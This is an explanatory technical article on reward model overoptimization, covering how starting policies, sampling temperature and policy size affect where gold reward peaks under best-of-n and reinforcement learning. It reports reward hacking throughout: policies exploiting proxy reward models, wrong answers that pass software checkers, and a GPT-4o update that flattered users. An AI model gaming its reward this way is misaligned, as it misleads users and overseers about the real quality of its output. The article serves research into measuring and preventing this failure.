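# How the starting policy and sampling settings shape reward overoptimization curves

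## What an overoptimization curve is, and what is held fixed when one is drawn

Reward model overoptimization is a failure in language model training. Developers train a language model to earn a high score from a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. The answers improve with the score up to a point, after which the score keeps rising but the answers get worse. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

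An overoptimization curve plots two scores against the amount of optimization a language model has undergone. The *proxy reward* comes from the reward model that the language model is optimized against, and the *gold reward* comes from a judge that the experimenters treat as the truth. The proxy reward rises with optimization, while the gold reward often rises to a peak and then falls. Overoptimization proper is the part of the curve past that peak.

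Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on post-training, distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on held-out ones, with the same measure applied to both. An overoptimized model scores higher on the reward model, even on held-out prompts, but the reward model measures the wrong thing. Lambert's example from production is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI shipped on April 25, 2025 and rolled back three days later. A reward model built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had outweighed the other training signals, and the chatbot validated nearly anything people told it, even though offline benchmarks had looked good.

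### The parts of the experiment

A pretrained language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. The founding study of overoptimization adopted their setup.

They first trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers to about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The resulting model is the *starting policy*. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning word for whatever chooses the actions, here the model that writes the answers.

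Next came the reward model. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a model to output one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. Training minimizes

−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

averaged over pairs, where y₁ is the answer the labeler preferred, y₂ is the other one and σ is the logistic function. Only the difference between two scores enters this loss, so the zero point is arbitrary and anyone comparing curves has to recentre the scores first.

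There are then two ways to optimize against the proxy reward. *Best-of-n* samples n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the policy's weights. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates an answer (a *rollout*), the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

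In deployment, the true measure of an answer is what people want, but fitting a curve to human judgments takes far more labels than a study can usually collect. The standard substitute, or gold judge, is a large reward model that labels the training pairs for a smaller one and later scores the optimized answers. Lambert's *Over Optimization* also describes a variant from Anthropic that splits the human comparisons in half, trains a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimizes against one and scores with both. Lambert reports that gains on the model being optimized against stop carrying over to the other at about 150,000 training samples.

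### KL divergence and temperature

The usual horizontal axis is the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) over answers y drawn from π.

Divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Suppose one answer in ten from the starting policy contains a worked example, and the optimized policy produces only those answers, in the same relative proportions as before. Each is now ten times as likely, so the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the general rule that when a policy is restricted to a subset of its answers, the divergence is minus the log of the subset's probability under the starting policy.

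Best-of-n does something close to this. Keeping the best of n answers is roughly like drawing from the top 1/n of the distribution, which suggests a cost of log n. The exact figure is a little lower:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

provided that the same answer practically never comes up twice. Ten answers cost 1.4 nats and a thousand cost 5.9. To reach 10 nats takes about 60,000.

Asked under the forum post *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* why they used KL rather than, say, the number of training steps, the research team replied that they mostly followed earlier work, and that KL also puts a hard constraint on how much the model's outputs can change. However, a nat of KL isn't guaranteed to mean the same thing for two different policies.

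*Sampling temperature* changes the distribution that answers are drawn from. Before each token (a word or a piece of one), a language model assigns a probability to every candidate. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If a model gives one token 80% and another 20% at T = 1, the probabilities become 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the most probable token. The effect compounds over an answer of a hundred tokens. For best-of-n, the same weights sampled at T = 0.5 and at T = 1 are two different starting policies.

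### The founding study

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this setup at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold judge was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They also trained two smaller proxies, which barely beat chance, and dropped them. Their policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned with two passes through the InstructGPT demonstrations.

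To make training data for the proxies, they had the policy write pairs of answers to the same prompt and always marked the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which they held back a tenth for validation. They then optimized against each proxy, with PPO and with best-of-n, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout.

One can estimate the gold reward of best-of-n from a single pool of N answers, which wastes fewer samples than drawing n new answers for each winner. The answers are sorted by proxy reward, and the winner's gold reward is averaged over every subset of size n. The answer ranked i-th from the bottom wins in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so its gold reward has weight C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n). The same pool can be used for every n up to N.

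Results for a single prompt show the effect of selection and how noisy it is. Asked the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the policy rambled about mussels at n = 1. At n = 10, the selected answer was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. At n = 100, it was a tornado full of sharp debris, and the proxy reward rose to 0.90 while the gold reward fell to −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, whose gold reward of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. The curves become smooth only after averaging over many prompts, and the gold reward counts as the true reward only because the experiment defines it that way.

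For the averages, Gao and colleagues found two formulas. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence and set the gold reward of the starting policy to zero. Then

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α sets how steeply gold reward rises at first and β how strongly the curve bends back down. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 and only then sampled up to n = 60,000, so its success between 6 and 10 nats was a real prediction. The reinforcement learning formula is less comfortable. Its slope at the origin is infinite, which cannot be right, and they kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

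Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d* = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d* = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is βd*. A caption in the paper labels α/2β as the maximum best-of-n gold score, but it is the value of d at which that maximum occurs. In both cases the peak's location depends only on the ratio α/β. If a change to the experiment doubles both constants, the peak becomes twice as high but stays at the same d.

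### One curve in numbers

A hypothetical best-of-n curve with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 peaks at a height of 0.80 when d* = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or n ≈ 147.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.80 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

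The curve is very flat near its peak. Gold reward changes by less than 0.04 between n = 100 and n = 1,000, so ordinary experimental noise would make it hard to tell where in that range the peak lies.

The peak's location is also sensitive to α. Raising α by 10%, to 0.88, moves the peak only from 4 nats to 4.84, but this more than doubles the number of samples, from n ≈ 147 to n ≈ 343. Reinforcement learning curves are even more sensitive, because the peak depends exponentially on the ratio α/β. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 the peak is at 20 nats, and raising α by 10% moves it to 33. A small effect of the policy or temperature on α, or a small error in the fit, could therefore shift the peak a lot.

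Curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-n should not be plotted on the same KL axis. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to reduce it through overoptimization. They note that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without changing either the proxy or the gold score. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

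### What they varied and what they left alone

| Setting | In the study by Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Size of the proxy | Varied, 3 million to 3 billion parameters |
| Comparisons used to train the proxy | Varied, up to 90,000 |
| Optimizer | Best-of-n and PPO |
| Penalty on KL during PPO | Varied in one experiment, otherwise zero |
| Size of the policy | 1.2 billion parameters in the main sweeps, with 6 billion as the only other size |
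| Fine-tuning of the policy | Fixed: two epochs on the InstructGPT demonstrations |
| Source of prompts, gold judge | Fixed |
| Sampling temperature | Not stated |
| Response cap | Not stated |

The experiments mostly varied the reward model. Larger proxies gave smoothly better curves, and for reinforcement learning a single α fitted every proxy size, so the improvement came from β alone. More comparisons also helped, but only once a proxy had more than about 2,000. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, ending a run sooner on the same curve, though the team warned that this result might be sensitive to other settings. The only policy comparison was between two sizes, which peaked at almost the same KL.

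The hyperparameter table in appendix C of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* has eight rows, covering learning rates, batch sizes and the internal settings of PPO, but it doesn't list the temperature or the response cap (the maximum number of tokens an answer may have). The nearest entry is "RL Timesteps per rollout", with the value 256. If a timestep is one token, as it commonly is when PPO trains a language model, answers were capped at 256 tokens. But PPO software also uses the phrase for the amount of experience gathered between updates, in which case the number need not limit the length of an answer.

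Gao and colleagues describe their setting as the same as that of the InstructGPT paper, in which Ouyang and colleagues sampled PPO rollouts at temperature 1 and capped responses at 1,000 tokens. Temperature 1 is therefore the best guess for the PPO curves. It is a weaker guess for best-of-n, which the InstructGPT PPO settings don't cover. The 1,000-token cap doesn't fit well with the 256.

The fixed fine-tuning recipe also matters, because it was one of several options. Ouyang and colleagues trained the models that would go on to PPO for two epochs, with 10% pretraining text mixed in, and the SFT models that they evaluated on their own for sixteen. The latter began to overfit on validation loss after one epoch, yet their reward model scores and human ratings kept improving with further epochs. So the length of fine-tuning changes where a policy starts on the reward scale. The demonstrations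 also affect response length. Contractors wrote most of the prompts, and half of the demonstrations for those prompts were 18 tokens or shorter, so a policy trained to imitate them will write short answers whatever the cap.

Later studies have mostly varied and fixed the same things. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and n up to 8,192, which is about 8 nats of KL. They summarize the earlier law as gold reward that grows like the square root of KL up to some budget and then declines. They find that the best achievable gold reward grows like √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. For the smallest proxy, that form explains 99.2% of the variance and log M explains 99.0%, so the exact shape is hardly settled.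 They varied the proxy's size, the noise in its labels and the optimizer. The policy was always Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the only temperature they give is 1.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models as the proxy judges and a 32-billion-parameter model as the gold judge. In one run, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 Elo points and then fell to 501 by step 460, a clear case of overoptimization. The original description of the experiments says responses were capped at 2,048 tokens, but the surviving launch script sets the cap at 1,500, and the settings for some of the plotted runs could not be recovered. The researchers disclose more about this than most papers do, and they tell readers to treat the caps as nominal.

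The α, β and peak of an overoptimization curve may depend on the policy and how it is sampled, as well as on the reward model. The curve is usually described as a property of the reward model. Gao and colleagues, for example, introduce α and β as numbers that may depend on the proxy's size, the size of its dataset "and so on". But their explanation of the downturn gives the policy a larger role. They attribute β mostly to answers drifting away from the proxy's training answers, on which its scores were reliable. In their setup, the policy wrote both the training answers and the ones that drift. A different model, a different fine-tuning set, a lower temperature or a longer length cap changes which answers appear and how far they are from the training answers.

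## Theory: what the starting distribution predicts about the peak

Theory predicts an overoptimization curve from quantities such as the spread of gold reward or the size of the proxy's error. These quantities are averages over the starting policy's answers, so a different starting policy gives different averages even if the reward model stays the same.

### How much of a proxy gain is real

The simplest model of a proxy is the gold reward plus noise. Suppose an answer has gold reward X and proxy reward X + Z, where the error Z is independent of X. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* includes a proof that if X and Z are both normal, then choosing answers whose proxy reward is one point higher raises their expected gold reward by

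Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points. The rest of the gain is luck. The same formula holds approximately when Z isn't normal but stays within narrow bounds.

The variances of gold reward and noise are both measured over the starting policy's answers. If each is 1, half of any proxy gain is real. If fine-tuning makes the answers more alike, so that the variance of gold reward drops to 0.25 while the noise variance stays at 1, only a fifth of the gain is real. But if the noise variance also drops to 0.25, the share stays at half. A narrower policy therefore doesn't have to do worse, because the result depends on how both variances change.

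The share is always positive, so this model predicts that gold reward rises in a straight line with proxy reward and never peaks. It can explain why gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward, but not why it turns down. Explaining the downturn requires something like drift away from the answers the proxy was trained on. In the paper's example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

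### A ceiling on the gain

Aouad and colleagues derived a bound that holds for any method of optimization:

gold gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of gold reward across possible answers, K is the maximum KL divergence allowed during optimization, in nats, and M is the number of comparisons available to train the proxy. The parameter p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. It stands in for how much comparisons on one prompt help with another.

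The bound combines two limits. First, a policy K nats of KL from the starting policy can gain at most σ√(2K), even if every gold reward is known. Second, M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and they carry no information about any other answer. With normally distributed rewards, the best of these relevant answers is at most about σ√(2 log 2pM) above the average. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the two limits cross at 8.7 nats, and more KL beyond that point doesn't raise the bound.

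The proof assumes that gold rewards are independent draws from one normal distribution, and that whoever picks the pairs to compare doesn't know the rewards. It also assumes a "reward-blind" starting policy, one no more likely to give a good answer than a bad one. This assumption fits fine-tuned policies poorly, since fine-tuning is meant to make good answers more likely. The starting policy can affect the bound only through σ, so if its answers vary half as much in quality, the bound is half as high. The bound levels off and never comes down, but an actual curve beneath it may or may not peak.

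### A toy model with a peak

The model below illustrates how the starting policy could move a peak. It doesn't come from the literature.

Let u be an answer's proxy reward, and suppose answers with proxy reward u have an average gold reward of au − bu², with a and b positive. Average gold reward then rises with u up to u* = a/(2b) and falls after it. Suppose also that u is normally distributed under the starting policy, with mean μ and standard deviation s, and that optimization raises the mean without changing the standard deviation.

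Ideal KL-regularized optimization maximizes proxy reward minus a penalty on KL. The solution multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential function of its proxy reward. If the proxy rewards are normally distributed, this shifts their mean without changing their variance.

Raising the mean by δ costs δ²/2s² nats. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, as before, δ = s√2 · d. The gain in gold reward is

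(a − 2bμ)δ − bδ² = d(α − βd), where α = (a − 2bμ)s√2 and β = 2bs².

This has the same form as the best-of-n formula in the founding study, but now α and β depend on the starting policy. As long as μ is below u*, the peak is at

KL* = (a − 2bμ)² / (8b²s²)

and its height is (a − 2bμ)²/4b. With a = 1 and b = 0.25:

| Starting policy | μ | s | KL at the peak (nats) | Gain at the peak | Mean proxy reward at the peak |
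|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Higher start | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Narrower | 0 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Higher and narrower | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 |

Every policy peaks at a mean proxy reward of 2. The policy that starts at 1 needs half the reference policy's shift in mean reward, which takes a quarter of the KL. The narrower policy needs the same shift as the reference policy, but high-scoring answers are rarer for it, so the shift takes four times as much KL. By the best-of-n formula for KL, the reference policy's 2 nats correspond to 19 samples, the higher-starting policy's half a nat to three or four, and the narrower policy's 8 nats to about 8,100. (Best-of-n also narrows the spread of the winners' scores, so its peak for the reference policy comes a bit later, at around 30 samples.) The proxy fails at exactly the same score for the narrower policy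 and the reference policy, but plotting the curves against KL could make the narrower one look far more robust to optimization.

The last row may apply to the one policy comparison in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where the larger policy started higher and gained less, yet peaked at almost the same KL. A higher start alone should have moved the peak to a lower KL. One possible explanation is that the larger policy also had a smaller spread, which would have kept the peak in place.

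The toy model's biggest omission is that a and b may change with the policy. One policy might reach a proxy reward of 2 with correct answers and another with long ones, so their gold rewards would differ at the same proxy reward. In the founding study's setup, the proxy is also trained on the policy's own answers, so a new policy would usually come with a new proxy. Real scores also aren't normally distributed. Each prompt has its own mean and spread, and changing the sampling temperature probably alters both.

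### Coverage

Another line of theory describes the starting policy by how often it writes good answers. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) compare the starting policy π₀ with a target policy π* that does well on the gold reward. Their coverage coefficient is

C = the average of π*(y) / π₀(y) over answers y drawn from π*.

A large C means poor coverage. If the target is the starting policy restricted to its correct answers, C is one over the starting policy's accuracy, so it is 2 for a model that is right half the time and 10 for one that is right a tenth of the time.

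They measure the proxy's error by ε, the root-mean-square difference between proxy and gold reward over the starting policy's answers. Best-of-n then falls short of the target, up to constant factors, by at most

R · C · log(R/ε) / n + ε√n,

where R is the highest possible reward. The first term is the risk that none of the n answers is good enough, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the damage from the proxy's mistakes. It grows because a larger search turns up answers that the starting policy seldom writes, and the proxy can be badly wrong about those without adding much to its average error.

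The sum is smallest when n is proportional to (R · C · log(R/ε) / ε)^(2/3), so a policy with worse coverage should draw more samples. Going from C = 2 to C = 10 multiplies the best n by 2.9. Huang and colleagues also prove a tighter bound when the ratio π*(y)/π₀(y) never exceeds some C∞. The first term then becomes R · exp(−n/C∞), and the best n is proportional to C∞. In the example with correct answers, all correct answers have the same ratio, so C∞ equals C. The same change in C then multiplies the best n by 5, which raises log n by about 1.6 nats.

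This agrees with the toy model that a better starting policy should peak sooner. But the theorem only bounds the shortfall from above, and the n that minimizes that bound needn't be the n at which a real curve peaks. The companion lower bound is also a worst case, showing that the shortfall grows like ε√n for some combinations of policy, proxy and gold reward. The theorem assumes independent samples, rewards between 0 and R, and n above a threshold proportional to C. It takes the proxy as given, and ε is an average over the starting policy's answers. A weaker policy might have a larger C and also write stranger answers, which would raise ε and bring the best n back down.

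Huang and colleagues sampled about 20,000 answers per prompt and drew smaller sets of n answers from them. The starting policies were Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-3B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-Mini, and four reward models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters served as proxies. The gold reward was correctness on GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (harder problems) and the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU. On GSM8K with the smallest reward model, accuracy rose and then fell as n grew. At n = 8,192, Phi-3-Mini's accuracy was 5.6% below its starting level with that reward model, but 13% above it with the largest.

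The paper proposes a more cautious selection rule, which penalizes straying far from the starting policy. In the tests where best-of-n lost its gains as n grew, this rule kept them. So the downturn also depends on the selection rule. The experiments were designed to compare the two rules, not to test whether the best n rises with C. That would require measuring coverage for each policy and comparing where the peaks fall.

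### What best-of-n can see

Best-of-n uses the proxy only to rank answers. Let Q(q) be the average gold reward of answers at percentile q of the proxy's ranking, counted among the starting policy's own answers. The winner of n draws has a percentile with density n·q^(n−1), so

gold reward of best-of-n = ∫ Q(q) · n · q^(n−1) dq, from q = 0 to 1.

With a fixed proxy and gold judge, the starting policy affects the curve only through Q. As n grows, the weight shifts toward the answers with the highest proxy scores. At n = 64, nearly half of the selected answers come from the top 1% by proxy score.

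Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, used this setup to ask when a peak, which they call the hacking threshold, exists. Their theorem is about methods controlled by one number, such as n, where raising the number steadily favours answers with higher proxy reward. It states that for any bounded gold reward, the curve is either monotone or has exactly one turning point. That leaves four possible shapes: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. At the threshold, a bit more optimization neither helps nor hurts, which for best-of-n gives the equation

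∫ Q(q) · (1 + n log q) · q^(n−1) dq = 0.

With a sample of answers scored by both judges, one can solve this for n without running the whole sweep.

The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose the gold reward is 0 below the 50th percentile of the ranking, 1 from the 50th to the 99th, 0 from the 99th to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. This reward is bounded, but its expected value is 0.49 at n = 1, 0.93 at n = 6, 0.06 at n = 500 and 0.99 at n = 50,000, so the curve rises, falls and rises again. The proof applies a classical result about sign changes to a function that varies with n, a case the result doesn't cover.

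*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this claim that holds, which is that the best-of-n curve has no more turning points than Q. If Q has a single peak, the curve therefore has at most one, and it is optimal to stop at the first extra sample that doesn't help. If Q never falls, the curve never falls either. The curve may also never fall when Q has a dip, because best-of-n can smooth the dip away. The two ends of Q, which Khalaf and colleagues use to tell the four shapes apart, aren't enough to determine the curve's shape. For example, if Q rises only up to the first percentile and declines from there, best-of-n gets worse from the second sample on.

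Gui and colleagues also bound how early a defect can show. If two versions of Q differ only in the top fraction δ of answers, their curves stay close until n is around 1/δ. Suppose the proxy gives its highest scores to a particular kind of bad answer. If the starting policy writes one in a hundred answers this way, best-of-n will start selecting them often at around n = 100. If it writes only one in a thousand this way, that won't happen until about n = 1,000, which is 2.3 nats later. Changing the fine-tuning data or temperature could therefore move a peak without any change to the reward model.

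The experiments in these two papers mostly vary the proxy. Khalaf and colleagues sampled 12,600 answers per prompt from one fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model and trained small proxies on different amounts of data. Some of the curves peaked. When a proxy disagreed with the gold reward throughout, the starting policy was already the best choice. Gui and colleagues used a reward model called Tulu to rescore a fixed set of 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems, once with the question visible and once without. Hiding the question moved the peak from n = 64 to n = 4, after which accuracy fell by six percentage points. They also examined public data with four starting policies, where downturns were rare and occurred only in code generation. With only 32 answers per prompt, that data can't show a peak at n = 100.

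### Heavy tails and uneven errors

Whether Q turns down at the top depends largely on the proxy's largest errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, a policy can achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy in KL divergence.

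The construction takes the answers whose proxy reward is above a threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, for a constant c. Because each of them scores above t, this adds roughly c to the average proxy reward. As t grows, the KL divergence from the starting policy goes to zero. Nearly all of the policy's answers stay the same, so the average gold reward barely changes if the gold reward has light tails. The proof doesn't need the proxy's error to be independent of the gold reward, but it shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely lead to other policies.

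With light tails and independent errors, they prove nearly the opposite. If gold reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's gold reward grows without limit as the KL penalty goes to zero.

Best-of-n can't concentrate on a few extreme answers so cheaply, because its KL divergence is tied to n. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a bound on its reward of order (log n)^(1/θ), for rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ). That rules out a huge proxy reward at almost no KL. It doesn't rule out an ordinary peak. For bounded gold rewards, Gui and colleagues worked out where best-of-n ends up as n grows:

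| Proxy error | Gold reward as n grows | Peak at a finite n? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent of gold reward | Approaches the maximum | No |
| Laplace (exponential tails), independent | Levels off between the starting average and the maximum | No |
| Student's t (heavy tails), independent | Returns to the starting average | Yes, if any n beats a single sample |
| Normal, with a larger spread on bad answers | Can end below the starting average | Possible |

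A peak in the third row may occur only at a large n. In their simulations up to n = 512, errors with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom (fewer means heavier tails) produced clear downturns. Errors with 30 did not, although in theory that curve must also fall eventually.

How heavy the tails of the reward distribution are depends on the policy that writes the answers as well as on the reward model that scores them. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 answers sampled from Llama 7B-chat at temperature 1, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one was so unlikely under Llama that using it for 1% of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise average proxy reward by less than 0.03. When Starling scored sequences of random tokens instead, the tails were heavier than a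 normal distribution's, but the evidence that they were heavy-tailed was ambiguous.

The founding study found overoptimization despite light tails. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this happened because the errors weren't independent of gold reward. They give an example in which the error is normally distributed for middling answers and zero for all others. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from middling answers, so further optimization eventually stops raising gold reward.

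Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out a case with a real downturn. Answers are either correct or wrong, and proxy scores are normal within each group, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises with n and eventually falls towards zero. At small n the averages decide who wins, and at large n the spreads do. The turnover is at roughly

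n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ).

All four numbers describe how the proxy scores the starting policy's answers, and n* is very sensitive to them. Suppose correct answers score 1 higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. Then n* is 23 if the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores is 1.4, but about 268,000 if it is 1.2. A modest change in the spread of the wrong answers' scores could therefore move the peak to an n too large for any feasible experiment.

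The starting policy's accuracy is central to the coverage bound but doesn't appear in this formula, partly because Yano and colleagues keep only the leading term. Their n* is the point where the best wrong answer's typical score catches up with the best correct one's, not the exact peak. A policy that is rarely right also produces many more wrong answers that could score high, which should matter at moderate n.

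### Exploits that score as well as correct answers

In some training the proxy is a program that accepts or rejects an answer, such as a set of software tests. The starting policy's influence is then easy to state exactly. Ideal KL-regularized optimization gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/λ ),

where r is the proxy reward and λ is the weight of the KL penalty. Two answers with the same reward get the same multiplier, so the ratio between them never changes. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, apply this known result to exploits, meaning wrong answers that the checker accepts. On each prompt, exploits make up the same share of accepted answers after optimization as before it, for every value of λ. The result assumes that the checker accepts all correct answers, that the starting policy gives every answer some probability, and that optimization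 reaches the exact optimum on each prompt.

Suppose the starting policy answers a prompt correctly 40% of the time and produces an exploit 10% of the time. Optimization can raise the acceptance rate from 50% to nearly 100%, with a KL divergence of up to 0.69 nats from the starting policy, and accuracy climbs from 40% towards 80%. If the exploit rate had been 1%, accuracy would have approached 98%. In both cases the curve flattens without turning down, at a level set by the starting policy. Best-of-n behaves the same way if it breaks ties at random. A learned reward model seldom gives two answers exactly the same score, so an exploit that scores slightly higher than the correct answers can displace them as optimization continues, and accuracy can peak and then fall.

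Actual training also departs from the ideal because all prompts share one set of weights. Li and colleagues studied this with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters learning 64 single-digit multiplication problems, small enough to compute the probability of every answer exactly. Before reinforcement learning, exploits made up about 13% of accepted answers. When the checker accepted a given wrong answer on only one problem, training cut that share to 2.5%, because training on the other 63 problems penalized the same string. When the checker accepted it on all 64, the share averaged 16% and ranged from 2% to 56% across runs. At a learning rate three times higher, the share rose by 60 percentage points on average. In models with separate parameters for each problem, the number of problems sharing the exploit made almost no difference.

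## Experiments that change the size of the starting model

The easiest way to get a better starting policy is to use a bigger one. If a better start brings an earlier peak, as the coverage bound and the toy model suggest, larger policies should peak sooner. Experiments have given mixed results. With larger policies, the peak stayed in the same place in one comparison, came sooner in another, and came later in a third. These results are hard to interpret, partly because researchers usually change something else along with the policy's size, most often the proxy.

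### Two policies with the same peak

The oldest comparison takes up a few paragraphs of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton fine-tuned GPT-3 models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters on the same demonstrations and optimized each against a 12-million-parameter proxy, with best-of-n and with PPO. They repeated the PPO runs with a 3-billion-parameter proxy and got similar results.

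The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less before the peak, most visibly under best-of-n. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues interpret that gap as a sign of how much a policy exploits the proxy. The similarity surprised them, because one might expect a larger policy to overoptimize faster.

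In best-of-n, KL depends only on n, so peaking at the same KL means the two policies had about the same best n. In PPO, KL depends on how far training has moved the weights. The 6-billion-parameter policy had moved less at any given step, so it must have peaked at a later step to peak at the same KL.

Gao and colleagues may not have used the same proxy for both policies. They trained their proxies on pairs of answers from "the policy", without giving its size. But in their discussion, they say larger policies have less to gain from "the same RM", which suggests that they used one proxy for both. If so, its training answers most likely came from the 1.2-billion-parameter policy, which they used in nearly all their other experiments.

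If so, the larger policy's answers were already somewhat unlike the proxy's training data before optimization began. If drift away from that data causes the downturn, the larger policy should have peaked sooner, but it didn't. If each policy had its own proxy instead, both started with answers similar to their proxy's training data, and the matching peaks are less surprising.

Gao and colleagues offer a hypothesis based on the equivalence between reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and Bayesian inference, where the starting policy is the prior and the reward is the evidence. Their main runs had no penalty, but they apply the argument to those runs because a penalty acted like early stopping in their setup. Under this hypothesis, a larger model is just a more accurate imitation of the people who wrote the demonstrations. Both policies would then approximate the same prior, so the reward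 should push them along similar paths. However, the larger policy started with a higher gold score, so the two priors differed in something that the gold judge rewards. The hypothesis works only if that difference is big enough to raise the curve but too small to move its peak.

They also warn that they could have missed a trend by testing only two sizes. Best-of-n curves are so flat near the top that peaks at "almost the same KL" could easily differ by a factor of two in n, which is only 0.7 nats of KL.

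### Larger policies that peak sooner

Raychev and colleagues tested four model sizes and found a clear shift only with one kind of judge. They trained Qwen3 policies with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to write stories, using online direct preference optimization (DPO). At each step, the policy writes two stories for each prompt and a proxy judge picks the better one. The update makes the chosen story more likely and the other less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the starting policy.

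The proxy judge had 4 billion parameters throughout and came in two versions. The "thinking" judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, while the "answer-only" judge gave its verdict straight away. Raychev and colleagues trained both on pairs of human-written stories labeled by the gold judge. The training data included no stories written by the policies, so neither judge had learned from one policy's outputs more than another's.

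| Policy | Step with the highest gold rating, thinking judge |
|---|---|
| 0.6B | Near the end of about 460 steps |
| 1.7B | Near the end |
| 4B | About 320 |
| 8B | About 130 |

With the thinking judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak of the four and began to decline first. The fall after a peak could be large. In the run described earlier, the gold rating of a 4-billion-parameter policy fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating under its own proxy judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. On the Elo scale, a drop of 302 points means the gold judge would prefer a story from step 320 to one from step 460 about 85% of the time.

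With the answer-only judge, by contrast, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at a rating of 1,488 at step 420, and the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1,736 at step 450, so neither had much time left to decline. Larger policies reached higher gold ratings with both judges. In a fit to all the runs, each doubling of policy size was associated with 176 more Elo points under answer-only judges and 119 more under thinking judges.

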